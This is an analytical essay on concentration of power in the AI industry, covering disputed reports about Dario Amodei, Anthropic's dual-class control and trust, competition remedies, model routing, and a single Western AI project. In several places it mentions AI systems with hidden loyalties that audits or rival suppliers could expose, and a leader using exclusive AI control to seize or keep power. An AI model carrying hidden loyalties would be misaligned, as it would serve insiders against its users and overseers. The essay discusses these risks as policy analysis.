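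Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. These measures would be useful even if a coup is very unlikely, because hidden instructions and dependence on one supplier also cause problems in ordinary times.

### The claim about "the only private company"

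In February 2026, Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power was concentrating in the AI industry. He said this had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo reports that Amodei saw some randomness in who ended up running the leading companies.

In August the investor Gavin Baker described Amodei's attitude very differently. On All-In, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker added that he probably wouldn't bet on it.

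Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called this completely false and said Baker's source was lying. According to *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), Douglas described concentrated economic power as one of the things Anthropic worries about most. The company's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, also denied the claim. Baker thanked Douglas for correcting the record, but wrote that multiple serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it.

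Amodei did not say in his reply whether he had made the remark, as both Sacks and Catalini noticed, but he rejected the idea behind it. According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but that this was very different from saying only one or a few companies would exist. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei blamed this tendency on the scaling laws, not regulation.

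Outsiders cannot determine who is right. Baker's account is second-hand, with no named source, date or exact words. Baker was also an early investor in SpaceX, which now competes with Anthropic. Douglas and de Marigny work for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, and neither can know everything Amodei has said in private. In an earlier, similar episode, Fortune (2025) quoted a company statement denying that Amodei had made an "only Anthropic" claim. The two episodes could mean that critics keep misrepresenting Amodei or that the stories have some basis in fact.

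Even if Amodei said it, the remark would be weak evidence about the number of frontier developers. It concerns every private company, including supermarkets and airlines, and Amodei has forecast on the record that there will be three or four AI suppliers.

### Who controls Anthropic

A few people can control a company even when it has strong competitors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes how Anthropic's October prospectus divides control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

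The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they can give away their shares without losing the special vote. The vote ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so three people could eventually cast the vote that seven share today.

The trust is a real check because its trustees have less reason than shareholders to put profit first. But customers and voters have no say in choosing the trustees, and the company's rules allow changes to the trust's power, even though that power has no end date.

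Informal power may be even more concentrated. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information, says Amodei seldom takes advice from outside a core circle. Some investors complained that he ignored the advice of experienced technology leaders even on serious threats, such as the company's conflict with the Pentagon. One compared him to a religious leader. These investors presumably wanted more influence, and a chief executive who resists investors may be better placed to delay an unsafe product.

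Like Anthropic, other developers are controlled by a few people. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Including Anthropic's seven founders, 11 people have voting control of four of the five American developers that pass the compute test. A sixth developer with the same kind of ownership would give customers more choice but add only a few people to that group.

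Competition still gives staff other places to work. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei has long feared that Sam Altman and OpenAI would control the most powerful AI. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders were able to leave OpenAI and build a rival. If only one developer remained, employees who distrusted its leaders could resign but would have nowhere else to do similar work.

### Remedies and their limits

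Narechania and Sitaraman, the law professors who see AI as a natural monopoly, would treat it more like a railway or an electricity network. In Goldstein and Salib's summary of these proposals, the government could regulate prices and products, finance competitors, build a public alternative or require more democratic governance of the companies. Narechania and Sitaraman want action soon, because a company that had already won the market would be much harder to regulate.

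Goldstein and Salib would leave modest market power alone for now. Utility rules require a regulator to decide what a good product is and what it should cost, and Goldstein and Salib argue that nobody can forecast AI well enough to do that. In their example, OpenAI's best model cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025. Its more capable successor cost $1.25 by August, so a price that looked fair in January would have been eight times too high. They also doubt that a public developer would achieve much, since private money is already plentiful and skilled engineers are scarce.

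Their argument against price controls is convincing while prices are falling this fast. It doesn't rule out other utility rules, such as a duty to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, which would limit a developer's power over access without anyone having to guess the right price. They also judge market power mainly by price, quality and innovation, so their argument barely addresses political influence or hidden loyalties. A public model six months behind the best might fail commercially and still be worth having if it could keep courts and hospitals running when a private supplier withdrew its service.

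Gahntz prefers measures that would help in most of his four possible markets. Governments could require AI and cloud services to work together, make it cheaper to change cloud supplier, buy from challengers and attach conditions to public spending on AI. For instance, a state that subsidised a data centre could insist that several developers have access to it. These rules are less risky than price controls because they don't depend on a forecast. But they mainly address power over prices and access, and would not stop a few insiders from misusing a model their company had never released.

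Another approach is to combine many models in one service. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes "judges", which score models on qualities such as accuracy or legality, and "routers", which use the scores to send each question to a suitable model. A small developer could then win business by being the best at one thing. The paper cites FrugalGPT, which queries one model at a time until an answer scores well enough. This cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality.

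The savings could be larger at 2026 prices. Routing 80% of output to MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million tokens, and 20% to Claude Opus 4.6, at $25, would cost an average of $5.92 per million tokens, 76% less than using Claude alone. Routing therefore weakens the leaders' power over prices but, like fast following, could push the weakest of them out.

Quirke and colleagues, several of whom work at the router developer Martian, acknowledge that a few companies could come to dominate routing itself. The owner of a popular router could favour its own models, much as a search engine can favour its own shops. Many specialised models are also adapted from a few large ones, so a router choosing among a thousand models might still depend on three or four developers.

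### Whether the West should have a single project

Some people would instead merge Western AI development into one government-backed project. The safety argument is that a merged project could spend several months of its lead over Chinese developers on testing, whereas a company with rivals three months behind would lose its lead by testing for that long. Guarding one project against spies might also be easier than guarding five.

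There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's founders. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reports that Amodei is uneasy about private companies building AI but suggests joint governance rather than sole government control.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would give the people who already command the army and the police exclusive access to the most advanced AI. It would also remove the second supplier that could expose a hidden loyalty in an AI system. They thought its benefits were uncertain, since China might respond to a national project by racing harder, and a single project would be a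 more tempting target for spies.

The democratic argument is weakest in the most important case, where a leader has exclusive control of the best AI and might not allow the next election to be fair. Giving Congress, the courts and several agencies their own access to the models could reduce this danger, as could having independent auditors check the models for hidden loyalties. But the project's supporters would have to secure these protections before the merger, when nobody yet knows which will be needed, because the project's leaders would have strong reason to resist adding them later.

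Shared rules on testing and pace could provide much of the safety benefit of a merger while leaving the companies separate. They would be harder to enforce than orders within one project, and they would not solve the security problem. If shared rules fail, a government can still merge the developers, whereas splitting up a national project once it had a large lead would probably require its leaders' consent.
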